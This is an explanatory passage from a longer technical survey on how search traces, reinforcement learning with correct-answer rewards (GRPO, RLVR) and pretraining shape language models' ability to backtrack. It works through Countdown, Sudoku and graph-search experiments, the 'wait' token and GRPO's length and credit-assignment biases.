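Many of the training searches end in failure, so the model is partly trained to imitate unsuccessful searches. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) addresses this by placing a failed stretch of search before each step of a known solution, so the example contains dead ends but still reaches the target.

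Each model had one attempt per puzzle in the comparison between 51.3% and 25.7%. But the search model's attempt could run to 4,096 tokens and try many combinations of numbers, while the solution-only model wrote three moves and stopped. The solution-only model could have made many attempts with the same computation, and Gandhi and colleagues did not test how many puzzles it would have solved that way.

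### Search against sampling at equal cost

Qin and colleagues ran that test on Countdown and on Sudoku, in which the solver fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 block contains the digits 1 to 9. For each game, they trained one model on depth-first searches and another on solutions only, then gave both the same amount of computation on 200 new puzzles.

The solution-only examples are the search traces with everything removed except the successful branch. In one example the target is 16 and the numbers are 96, 11, 78 and 22. The search starts with 96 − 78 = 18 and then tries 22 − 11 = 11, which leaves {18, 11} and leads to 7 and 29. It returns to {11, 22, 18}, tries 18 − 11 = 7, and fails twice more. It then tries 22 ÷ 11 = 2, which leaves {18, 2}, and reaches the target with 18 − 2 = 16. The solution-only version has three moves: 96 − 78, 22 ÷ 11 and 18 − 2.

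| | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | four numbers, three moves | about 20 of 81 cells filled at the start |
| Puzzles used to make the training data | 500,000 | about 3 million |
| Puzzles solved by the search program | 57% | 98% |
| Size of the main models | 17 million parameters | 38 million parameters |
| Better method at equal computation | repeated sampling | written search |

The search model wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The solution-only model made several independent attempts, and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was correct. To match the two, Qin and colleagues estimated the cost of a text of T tokens as

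cost = L × [a × T + w × T(T + 1)/2],

where L is the number of layers, w is the number of values that represent each token, and a is the number of multiplications a layer does per token regardless of the text's length. The second term is the cost of attention. Making N attempts multiplies the whole cost by N.

For the Countdown models, L is 8, w is 512 and a is about 2.2 million, so one 4,096-token search takes as much compute as about eleven attempts of 512 tokens, the longest text the solution-only model could handle. If the attempts were shorter, the same compute would allow more of them. Attention accounts for about a third of the search's compute. In a network eight times as wide, it would account for about 6% at the same length, so part of the search model's disadvantage came from the small size of the networks.

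On Countdown, the solution-only model did better than the search model at every budget. The search model solved 102 of the 200 puzzles even with all 4,096 tokens. Each doubling of computation raised the solution-only model's accuracy by about the same amount, but the search model gained less and less as its traces grew. On Sudoku, the search model did better at every budget, although its lead narrowed as the budget grew.

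### Why the two games gave opposite results

One explanation is that the Countdown model had copied a poor search. Qin and colleagues counted how many wrong endings the model reached before finding each solution. This count correlated with the number of wrong endings in the depth-first program's search of the same puzzle. The solution-only model, which was trained without any search order, solved most of its puzzles in fewer than ten attempts. For a given number of mistakes, the search model solved nearly the same set of puzzles as the program, whereas the solution-only model solved a very different set.

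Finding a better search to copy proved difficult. The depth-first program sometimes discarded the right branch early and stopped. Breadth-first search could avoid this by keeping more branches, but its traces then became much longer. The 2025 paper *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* also reports that, when the programs discard unpromising branches and have a limited budget, some Countdown puzzles are solvable only by depth-first search and others only by breadth-first search. When Qin and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of 32 search strategies, it improved and came close to the success rate of its examples, but it still did not beat the solution-only model.

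The search model also wrote out more than it needed to. Qin and colleagues suspected that the network could work out the last move of each branch internally, so they trained another model on traces with that move removed. It solved 124 puzzles instead of 102. By the paper's own counts, the new model solved 41 puzzles that the original had missed and missed 19 that the original had solved, which contradicts the paper's description of the new set as a superset of the old one. The shorter traces brought the new model close to the solution-only model, though Qin and colleagues report that the solution-only model kept an advantage at larger budgets.

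*Search, Fail, Recover* gives some further evidence on how much failure to include. The paper tested Qwen3-4B, a small pretrained model, on 4 × 4 Sudoku. Keeping a compact record of the failed branch after a backtrack helped the model avoid repeating the mistake. But for models trained with the paper's main method, going over the failed paths three times in training instead of once usually lowered the share of puzzles solved.

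Tree depth is another likely reason for the difference between the games. A Countdown solution has three moves, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill. Suppose a model makes each choice correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete three moves without a mistake 86% of the time, but 55 cells only 6% of the time. After a mistake, backtracking can keep most of the correct work, while a fresh attempt discards all of it. In one Sudoku training example, the search guesses the values of three cells and finds that both options for the third lead to a contradiction. It then keeps the first guess, changes the second, and solves the puzzle.

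To test this, Qin and colleagues joined two Countdown games. The player had to use four numbers to make a fifth, then use it with three more numbers to reach the final target. The solution-only model's lead over the search model shrank, and at some budgets the search model did better. They also made the Sudoku puzzles shallower by filling in ten more cells at the start. This reduced the search model's lead at 38 million parameters, but the result at 17 million was unclear.

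The quality of the training examples also differed between the games, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of depth. The depth-first program solved only 57% of the Countdown puzzles, and the search model already solved nearly that many. Larger search models, up to 144 million parameters, did no better, although larger solution-only models did. In Sudoku, the program solved nearly every puzzle, which left room for larger models to imitate it better, and both kinds of model improved with size. A backtracking model trained on a much better Countdown search might therefore have done better against the solution-only model, even though Countdown's search tree is shallow.

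### What reinforcement learning changed

Imitation does not reward a search model for searching more efficiently than its examples. Qin and colleagues next trained both Countdown models with GRPO, which scores each attempt against others on the same problem. They rewarded correct solutions and used the same puzzles as before, so any improvement had to come from the models' own attempts. They did not use GRPO on the Sudoku models.

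The search model improved at every token budget. With 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose from 51% to nearly 70%, while the program it had imitated reached 57%. Its mistakes followed the program's less closely than before, and for a given number of mistakes, the set of puzzles it solved differed more from the program's. This fits the proof that, in a simplified route-finding problem, rewarding a model's own attempts teaches it to leave bad branches efficiently. But the experiment does not isolate which part of the search improved. The model might have chosen better first moves, given up on dead ends sooner, or made fewer copying and arithmetic errors.

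GRPO changed the solution-only model differently. After training, the model solved about 42% of the puzzles in a single attempt, more than any of the handwritten search strategies the team had tried. It could already solve all the puzzles in that 42% before GRPO if it had up to 64 attempts, but reinforcement learning made it much more likely to solve them on the first attempt. Its attempts also became more alike, so extra ones added little, and at larger budgets it did worse than before GRPO. Larger models can lose diversity in the same way.

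The difference makes sense given what counts as one attempt. The search model can try many combinations of numbers in a single attempt, and it gets the same reward whether the first or the tenth succeeds, so trying something different after a failure helps it earn the reward. The solution-only model gets one combination per attempt, and GRPO rewards each attempt separately, so training doesn't reward it for keeping a second approach available for puzzles where its usual one fails.

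Even after reinforcement learning, the search model only roughly matched what the solution-only model had achieved on Countdown through repeated sampling before any reinforcement learning. The case for teaching backtracking is that, after GRPO, the search model kept improving with longer traces, while the solution-only model lost much of its benefit from extra attempts. A training method that preserved the variety of those attempts might change the comparison.

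The test also used only 200 puzzles, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. The gains from GRPO are larger than that, but small gaps between models at a single budget may be due to chance.

### Imperfect checkers and larger models

The advantage of repeated sampling depended on the perfect checker that both games allow. When Qin and colleagues instead chose the most frequent solution, without using the checker, the Countdown model did about as well as it did with one attempt. This is partly because a Countdown puzzle can have several correct solutions, which split the vote. Voting suits competition mathematics better, because different lines of reasoning can arrive at the same number.

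A written search depends on checking too, but the model does it within the trace by comparing each result with the target. In Countdown, this only requires recognising whether two numbers are equal. In a long proof or software without tests, a model could miss a dead end or abandon a correct line, and with several independent attempts, the user would have to choose among them. Because checking is so easy in Countdown, the experiment doesn't show which approach would suffer more from unreliable checking.

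A written search can also take longer than independent attempts that use the same amount of computation, because the attempts can run simultaneously, while each token of the search must be generated after the one before it. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025) tries to combine the two approaches by training a model to split its search into branches that run at the same time, which also avoids having to fit the whole search into one long text.

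Qin and colleagues' models had no general pretraining and used vocabularies of about a hundred tokens. A pretrained model begins with knowledge of arithmetic, some ability to correct itself and many ways of approaching a problem. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied pretrained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models on solutions containing a fixed number of wrong branches, each followed by a return to the last correct state, and then applied reinforcement learning. Besides Countdown and Sudoku, they used Arc 1D, an easier puzzle in which the model has to find the rule that transforms a row of cells.

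The results for Qwen2.5-3B, given as the percentage of puzzles solved in one attempt after both stages, were:

| Backtracks in each example | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1 | 38.9 | 14.4 |
| One | 86.9 | 69.7 | 0.0 |
| Two (five in Sudoku) | 86.1 | 60.8 | 28.9 |
| Three (ten in Sudoku) | 84.8 | 32.4 | 0.0 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles need more backtracking in the training examples. The results for all three models they tested support this on Arc 1D, where no backtracks worked best, and on Countdown, where one worked best. The Sudoku results are less clear. Both Qwen2.5 models did best with five backtracks, but Qwen2.5-3B scored zero with either one or ten, which looks more like unstable training than a smooth relationship with difficulty. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored between 23% and 27% with any number from one to ten.

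Examples still mattered for Sudoku. When Cai and colleagues applied reinforcement learning without first showing the model any searches, the reward stayed at 0.1, the score for a correctly formatted answer. The model never found enough correct solutions to learn from. Training on written searches can thus give reinforcement learning a starting point, even when the searches are not good enough to be worth imitating on their own. Because this study measured single attempts, it does not show whether the solution-only models would have caught up through repeated sampling with the same amount of compute.

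Building on earlier attempts helped a larger model in a different setting. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-5 proposed ways to improve the training of a small language model, and a program ran the proposals and returned the results. Over three rounds of 80 proposals, the search that used earlier results beat independent sampling with the same total number of proposals. But an outside program managed this search, and each round added new experimental results, whereas a Countdown model that backtracks from a dead end has only what it has already written.

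## How reward for a correct answer can teach a model to turn back

After Qin and colleagues rewarded their Countdown search model for correct answers, it outperformed the program whose searches it had learned to copy. The reward didn't specify when to backtrack or where to return. Wei and Kim work out step by step, for a very simple search problem, how a reward given only at the end can still teach a model to backtrack efficiently.

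### A graph with one real choice

In Wei and Kim's problem, a model walks through a graph until it reaches a target. It starts at a source and moves to a fork, where it chooses one of W branches. Each branch runs through K stages and ends at a leaf. One of the W leaves is the target, so all the other branches are dead ends.

Each stage is two points joined by L parallel edges, and a single edge connects each stage to the next. Going from the fork to a leaf takes 2K + 1 moves, K across the stages and K + 1 along the single edges. All L edges in a stage lead to the same place, so only the choice at the fork affects where the model ends up.

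The parallel edges make it harder to return to the fork by chance. Suppose the model has reached a wrong leaf, turned back and crossed one stage towards the fork. One edge now continues towards the fork, while L edges lead back across the stage it has just crossed. A model that picks an edge at random continues towards the fork with probability 1/(L + 1), which is 1/6 when L = 5.

The model is a table of probabilities for the next move. These depend only on the edge the model last used and the direction it went, not on earlier moves or which leaf is the target. In pretraining, the model learns which moves the graph allows and gives them equal probability.

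### Why shortest routes do not teach the way back

In the supervised version, the examples are shortest routes from the source to a leaf. Every move leads away from the fork, and training raises the probability of continuing forward until it is nearly 1. No example contains a move back towards the fork, so training doesn't change what the model does after such a move. It still picks its next move at random, as it did after pretraining.

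Together, these two habits trap the model. A wrong leaf has only one edge, so the model has to turn back there. On the way back, it sooner or later picks an edge that leads away from the fork. Its training then takes it to the same leaf, and it has to start again. It gets out only when it happens to choose the edge toward the fork at every step of a single return.

For L = 5, the probabilities in the paper imply the following average numbers of moves from a wrong leaf back to the fork.

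| Stages in the branch | After pretraining only | After training on shortest routes | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 3 |
| 2 | 44 | 213 | 5 |
| 3 | 87 | 1,580 | 7 |
| 15 | 1,729 | about 3 × 10¹³ | 31 |

Training on correct routes makes the model much slower to leave a wrong branch. The pretrained model also takes wrong branches often, but it soon turns back, so each mistake adds only a few moves.

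Ignoring constant factors, Wei and Kim state the expected time for the whole search as W × L^K after supervised training and W × K after RLVR. In their experiment, W and K are both 15 and L is 5. The model trained with RLVR takes 31 moves to reach a leaf and, if the leaf is wrong, 31 moves to return. It picks a branch at random each time, so on average it enters 14 wrong branches before the right one. The search therefore takes an average of 14 × 62 + 31 = 899 moves, or 900 with the first move from the source.

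For the supervised model, L^K alone is about 3 × 10¹⁰, which underestimates the search time. In Wei and Kim's recurrence, each additional stage multiplies the time by (L + 1)²/L, which is close to L only when L is large. When L = 5, this factor is 7.2, and the whole search takes more than 400 trillion moves on average. The pretrained model would need about 50,000 moves.

### How the reward trains the return

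Under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a rollout receives 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for every move. Every rollout continues until it reaches the target, so their rewards differ only because of their lengths. Most rollouts enter wrong branches and have to move backward to leave them, which the shortest routes never do. Rollouts that take longer to leave a wrong branch score lower.

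Let h(m) be the average number of moves that the model still needs after making move m. When the model is heading back towards the fork, training makes it more likely to continue if

visits × [h(turn round) − h(continue)]

is positive on average over the W possible targets. Here "visits" is the expected number of times the model passes that point in that direction before it finds the target. Continuing back earns no reward of its own. It becomes more likely because it shortens the rest of the search.

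Early in training, the expression can be negative in the middle of a branch. A model heading back there should continue if it is returning from the leaf, but it may have turned around by chance halfway along, and the target could still be farther out on the branch. Training can therefore briefly make the model less likely to continue back from these points.

Meanwhile, the model learns to keep going forward once it has started, so it stops turning back before it reaches the leaf. Soon, whenever it is heading back, it has almost certainly visited the leaf. The expression then becomes positive at every depth, and the probability of continuing back rises towards 1. The direction of the last move now serves as a one-bit record of whether the branch has failed.

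### How far the proof reaches

The model in the proof has to learn only one step of a written backtrack, which is to keep going back once it has started. The leaf forces it to turn back, the fork is the only place worth returning to, and the graph records its position.

The model doesn't learn to avoid branches it has already tried, because it cannot remember them. Wei and Kim keep the choice at the fork random throughout, so the model may even re-enter the branch it has just left. Finding the right branch among the 15 therefore takes an average of 15 entries, whereas a searcher with a list of visited branches would need 8.

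Lack of memory also causes most of the supervised model's trouble. Wei and Kim consider adding an outside program that blocks any move the model has already made in the same direction. The supervised model's search time then falls to order W × K × L, while the RLVR model's remains order W × K, so the exponential gap shrinks to a factor of L. A language model can consult its whole trace, so a gap of trillions is unrealistic for it. But it may not use that record, as the loops between Wikipedia pages showed.

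Without the length penalty, every rollout in this setting would earn exactly 1 and the model would learn nothing. Wei and Kim expect that a fixed limit on the number of moves would also work, since a slow search would then fail, but they do not prove it. Qin and colleagues' Countdown training was closer to that version, since it rewarded correct answers and limited trace length. The proof also uses exact averages over all possible rollouts, whereas real training has to estimate them from a few attempts, which may all fail.

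Supervised training fails here because of the examples it uses. Wei and Kim also prove that a pretrained model can learn to search in order W × K time by imitating the RLVR model's traces, which include turning back. Reinforcement learning helps by producing such traces without anyone having to write them.

Reward for a correct answer can teach a model to turn back only if the model already does so sometimes. The pretrained model in the proof continues back with a probability of at least 1/(L + 1) at every point, and training only has to raise that probability. A pretrained language model, however, might almost never write that an approach has failed and try another.

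### What has to be there before training starts

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared two small pretrained models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown. They gave both the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning with PPO. The models started with similarly low scores, but around step 30 Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

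Gandhi and colleagues looked for the cause in four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to count how often each appeared in the traces. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, and it checked and backtracked more as it improved. Llama-3.1-70B showed more of the habits than the 3-billion-parameter version but still rarely backtracked, so greater size alone was not enough to make backtracking common.

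To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen, and it did just as well when all the example traces reached wrong answers. Two control models, first trained on either empty reasoning or placeholder text as long as the real traces, ended at about 30–35%, so longer answers alone did not explain the gain.

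When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning increased checking and backtracking and reduced the other two. Every set of examples with any of the habits included backtracking, so the experiment does not show whether checking alone would have been enough.

Traces written for Countdown might have taught Llama something useful only for that game, so Gandhi and colleagues also tested ordinary mathematical text. They selected documents that contained the four habits and had a model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers. After further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text, followed by reinforcement learning, Llama again reached Qwen's level. It did not when the pretraining used a matching set of documents with few of the habits. Since both sets were rewritten in the same way, the difference probably came from the habits.

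Cai and colleagues also found that the example traces did not have to be correct. They took Countdown traces from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, and sorted them into three groups: right answers, wrong answers and no readable answer. Models first trained on any of the three groups reached similar rewards during reinforcement learning. But when the team paired each puzzle with a trace for a different puzzle, reinforcement learning failed and accuracy was 0%. These traces still contained backtracking, but the model learned from them to write about the wrong puzzle, and Cai and colleagues think it learned this too strongly for reinforcement learning to undo.

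A model can learn how to test one combination and move on to another even from a trace with a wrong answer. During reinforcement learning, the checker then rewards the model's attempts that reach a correct answer. The best number of backtracks to include in the examples depended on the game.

Reinforcement learning does not always need examples of backtracking to start from. Cai and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-3B on eight kinds of puzzle, with no fine-tuning beforehand, and the model improved. On Countdown, the trained model wrote out a simple search: it listed several sums, wrote that they missed the target and tried others. On a task that asks for the rule behind some lists of numbers, it stated the rule and answered directly. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on short traces from these trained models and repeated the reinforcement learning. The added fine-tuning helped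 on six of the eight tasks, but not on Countdown or Sudoku, the two that most clearly call for search.

This limits the claim that the four habits are a precondition for improvement. They seem to matter most where a solver has to try alternatives, and Qwen already had some of them. For models that lack them, *SkillFactory* (2026) provides examples without a stronger teacher. It rearranges the model's own attempts into traces that include checking and retrying, then fine-tunes the model on these traces before reinforcement learning.

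### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* is the best-known report of a model learning to reconsider its work. It describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, with no example traces. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and the output followed the required format. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew longer, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent.

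DeepSeek illustrates the change with an algebra problem. The model squares an equation twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, and then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It goes back to the original equation and squares it again. The printed example breaks off there, so it shows the model turning back but not whether the second attempt was better.

DeepSeek concludes that R1-Zero developed strategies such as reflection by itself, because nobody had taught it how to reason. The training run shows that a reward for correct answers can greatly increase reflection, but whether the reward created it depends on what the pretrained model could already do. Attempts also grew longer partly because DeepSeek doubled their maximum length at step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped.

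In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reconsidered its work in only 0.6% of cases on a set of mathematics problems. They then gave it the beginning of a trace from a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, cut off just before that version wrote "wait". The pretrained model now produced a reflection in 18.6% of cases. So it could produce reflections, although it almost never did when working from its own text. The borrowed text may have helped by giving the model a style to imitate as well as a reason to reconsider.

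Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared the inner workings of pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with those of a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. They ran the same traces through the pretrained model, averaged its activations shortly before points where the trace backtracked, and subtracted its average activations at other points. This gave them a list of differences that they could add to either model's activations as it wrote.

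Adding the differences made the fine-tuned model backtrack much more often but had no such effect on the pretrained model. The differences did not directly raise the probability of the word "wait". Ward and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already represented something relevant to backtracking, and that fine-tuning taught the model to act on it.

This account falls between the view that the pretrained model already has the complete skill and the view that later training creates it from scratch. The evidence comes from one model, which learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The signal also appeared in much text where no backtracking followed, and it was absent before some backtracks, so it can be only part of the mechanism.

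### Where the word "wait" comes from

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked the use of the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model that hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the word remained below one use per 20,000 tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model, went from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Similar phrases, such as "hold on" and "let me check", did not replace it.

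Models that often used the word "wait" had usually learned it from training text. Of 14 models that started without it and learned from reasoning traces, 13 adopted it. In OLMo-3, whose developers released every stage of its training, "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4 uses per thousand tokens during a middle stage of pretraining that included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then increased the rate to more than 12.

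The one exception among the 18 was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its pretrained version wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote it about once every 3,400 tokens, mostly in genuine corrections. Kou and colleagues suspect that its pretraining data included some reasoning traces. Even so, the case shows that reinforcement learning can make a very rare expression much more common.

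Reward for a correct answer can also remove a model's habit of writing "Wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 traces in which many sentences began with "Wait", until it used the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After they applied GRPO for 400 steps, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word did not appear in about 3 million tokens of output.

The models that didn't write "wait" may still have been backtracking. Late in Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown training, Qwen stopped writing comments about its failed attempts and tried one combination after another until it found the right one. Counting uses of "wait" would miss that search. The "wait" study is therefore strong evidence about where the word comes from, but weaker evidence about the origin of backtracking itself.

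Reinforcement learning can also change how closely the word "wait" is tied to actual mistakes. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error they had inserted. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" soon after 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without one. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model had become better at distinguishing errors from correct steps, though it also raised more false alarms.

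Counting reflections with a language model, rather than by counting words, can also give wrong results. On a sample of 60 sentences from OLMo-3, one model's labels showed revisions falling from 26.0% to 12.9% during reinforcement learning. Human experts found a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%, and a second model's labels roughly matched theirs. Gandhi and colleagues also used a language model to count the four habits, but their main comparison between prepared and unprepared models uses the share of puzzles solved, which doesn't depend on a model's labels.

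The question remains partly open for R1-Zero because it has 671 billion parameters, while the models that Kou and colleagues followed through reinforcement learning had at most 32 billion. Their results still show that a sudden increase in "wait" doesn't by itself prove that a model has discovered reflection, since reward can also make a model use a word it already knew more often.

### How reward builds new strategies from familiar steps

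Reinforcement learning could combine parts of a strategy that a model already has from pretraining. This is hard to test in ordinary language models because nobody knows everything in their pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language with known rules.

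Each rule lets the model replace a string of letters with one letter, such as "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a", or do the reverse. In pretraining, the model saw long random chains of these steps, one rule at a time. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. The reward depended only on the final letter and on whether the steps were in the right format. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens.

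The model learned to combine steps. For example, it rewrote "bae" directly as "a", skipping the intermediate "bc". It also learned to apply two separate rules in the same step. These valid shortcuts were rare at first but became more common than single-rule steps after about 12,500 rounds of training. The pretrained model had solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

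Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts, which improved faster at first but then levelled off. That method also produced many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules of the language. It copies everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened not to prevent the right ending. GRPO also uses the failures. Its effect on a particular kind of step is proportional to

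(share of correct attempts that contain it) − (share of failed attempts that contain it).

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the 4 correct attempts and 9 of the 12 failed ones. Fine-tuning on the correct attempts trains the model to imitate the shortcut in the two that contain it. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely, because it appears in 75% of failed attempts but only 50% of correct ones. In the same way, GRPO can make backtracking more likely when it appears more often in correct attempts than in failed ones.

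The shortcuts emerged reliably only when the pretraining text contained runs of shortening steps. A model that had seen about as many shortening steps, but less often in succession, developed far fewer shortcuts. So a model needed some experience of applying the rules in sequence, as well as knowledge of the individual rules.

The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one component at a time, using made-up symbols so it could not rely on circuits it already knew. It solved 39 of 40 problems that this method could finish within the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. Every solution used a valid shortcut. On 7 of 9 circuits, the model also correctly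 applied a kind of shortcut that its training had never required.

In both tests, the token limit favoured solutions with fewer written steps. Backtracking adds steps, so these experiments do not show that a model would assemble a new way of backtracking as readily as it assembled shortcuts.

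## Rewarded mistakes, length and reasoning that no longer matches the choice

Because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, a correct answer also rewards any wrong turn on the way to it.

### One score for a mistake and its recovery

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at reaching 10 from 2, 3 and 5, and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. GRPO gives each correct attempt an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure about −0.58. One correct attempt starts with 2 + 3 and goes straight to the answer. The other starts with 2 × 5, fails twice, returns to {2, 3, 5} and then solves the puzzle. Its mistaken first step gets the same +1.73 as the later step back to {2, 3, 5}.

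Only the failed rollouts can correct this. If four of the six failures also started with 2 × 5, they contribute −2.31 and the total for that move is −0.58. If only two did, the total is +0.58, and the model becomes more likely to start with a dead end.

Over many groups, the wrong turn becomes less likely because attempts that start with 2 × 5 usually succeed less often than others, even if the model sometimes recovers. Subtracting the group mean does not change the average direction of the updates. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives this result. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, multiplying every token's update by the same constant produces changes that cancel on average.

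Training discourages the initial mistake less as the model gets better at backtracking. If the model recovered from 2 × 5 every time, attempts with that start would succeed as often as any others, so rewarding only correct answers would not discourage the mistake.

### Why the correction is noisy

If a model succeeds 20% of the time after a wrong turn and 30% otherwise, and each group of eight has four attempts of each kind, the update pushes the model away from the wrong turn in 47% of groups and towards it in 22%. In the other 31%, both kinds succeed equally often and the update favours neither. Summed over a hundred such groups, the updates push the model towards the wrong turn less than once in a thousand times.

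Each group is much less informative when successes are rare. With success rates of 2% and 3%, 82% of groups contain no correct attempt and provide no training signal. Most of the rest contain exactly one, which gets an advantage of +2.65. In about 40% of those groups, the correct attempt started with the wrong turn. Successes can be this rare in real training. *InT* (2026) reports that more than 80% of groups had no correct rollout when training began on a selection of Olympiad-level mathematics problems.

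Long traces add noise because each choice has less effect on the result. The number of rollouts needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size. Judging a choice that changes the chance of success by one percentage point therefore takes about a hundred times as many rollouts as judging one that changes it by ten.

### Giving credit to individual steps

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists four common responses: relying on many samples, training a second model to score the steps, adding search or checking when the model is in use, and starting with easier problems. In November 2026, Verma still described a single outcome reward, spread over the whole attempt, as the standard method for models that use tools over many steps.

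A model that scores steps needs a rule for mistakes that the solver later corrects. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a partial trace, and every continuation of it, as wrong once the trace contains a logical error. If a solver wrote 2 × 5 = 12 and then corrected itself, the trace would still count as wrong. Writing 2 × 5 = 10 is a poor choice in this puzzle but not a logical error, so the rule would not mark it. A scorer meant to teach backtracking would have to detect the poor choice and reward the recovery.

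*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) restarts the model from a point partway through an attempt, generates several continuations and compares their rewards, so no steps need to be labelled. From {3, 10}, continuations that go back to the start sometimes succeed, while those that continue forward never do, so the comparison gives credit to the return without also rewarding 2 × 5. One version restarts at random steps. In the other, the model identifies the faulty step in a failed attempt. This version consistently beat both random restarts and standard GRPO, but it depends on the model being able to find its own mistake.

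For agents that work over many turns, *TRACE* (2026) assigns credit to each turn without extra continuations or a second network to estimate progress.

### How dividing by length changes the incentive to revise

GRPO's original formula also divides each attempt's update by the attempt's length in tokens, so each token in a long attempt counts for less. The table shows the effect on four of the eight attempts, with lengths chosen for illustration.

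| Attempt | Tokens | Advantage | Advantage ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, direct | 100 | +1.73 | +0.0173 |
| Correct, after 2 × 5 and a return | 300 | +1.73 | +0.0058 |
| Failed, stops early | 100 | −0.58 | −0.0058 |
| Failed, keeps trying | 600 | −0.58 | −0.0010 |

Liu and colleagues call this a length bias. It favours short attempts among the correct ones and long attempts among the failures. It also changes how many failures are needed to cancel the credit for a rewarded wrong turn. Without the division, three failures of any length that start with 2 × 5 cancel the credit that the move gets from the 300-token success. With the division, one failure is enough if it is 100 tokens long, but six are needed if each is 600 tokens long. Adding text to a failing attempt therefore reduces the penalty on each token, whether or not the text explores anything new.

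The researchers proposed a version called Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with each version, and at first the traces grew longer in both as the reward rose. Once the reward was rising more slowly, the traces kept growing with GRPO but not with Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy.

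Growing traces are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to reconsider its work. That includes the traces of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose growth many people took as a sign of new reasoning ability. Liu and colleagues also tested R1-Zero's pretrained base model on 500 mathematics problems, and it already wrote "wait" and proposed to check its work in some of its answers. So R1-Zero's reflection probably started in pretraining too.

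Researchers disagree about how much the length bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects of correct and failed attempts roughly balance in GRPO, and that the bias matters more in a related method, GSPO. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025), the balance depends on difficulty, because most attempts at hard problems fail, which pushes length up until the model can solve the majority. In experiments reported in *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both correct and incorrect attempts wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct attempts, which supports the idea that failures drive the growth in length.

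Liu and colleagues' comparison does not show how large the effect of dividing by length is, because Dr. GRPO removes a second division at the same time. They also found the division by length in all five open-source implementations of PPO that they examined, although PPO's published formula does not include it.

### How a length penalty changes it

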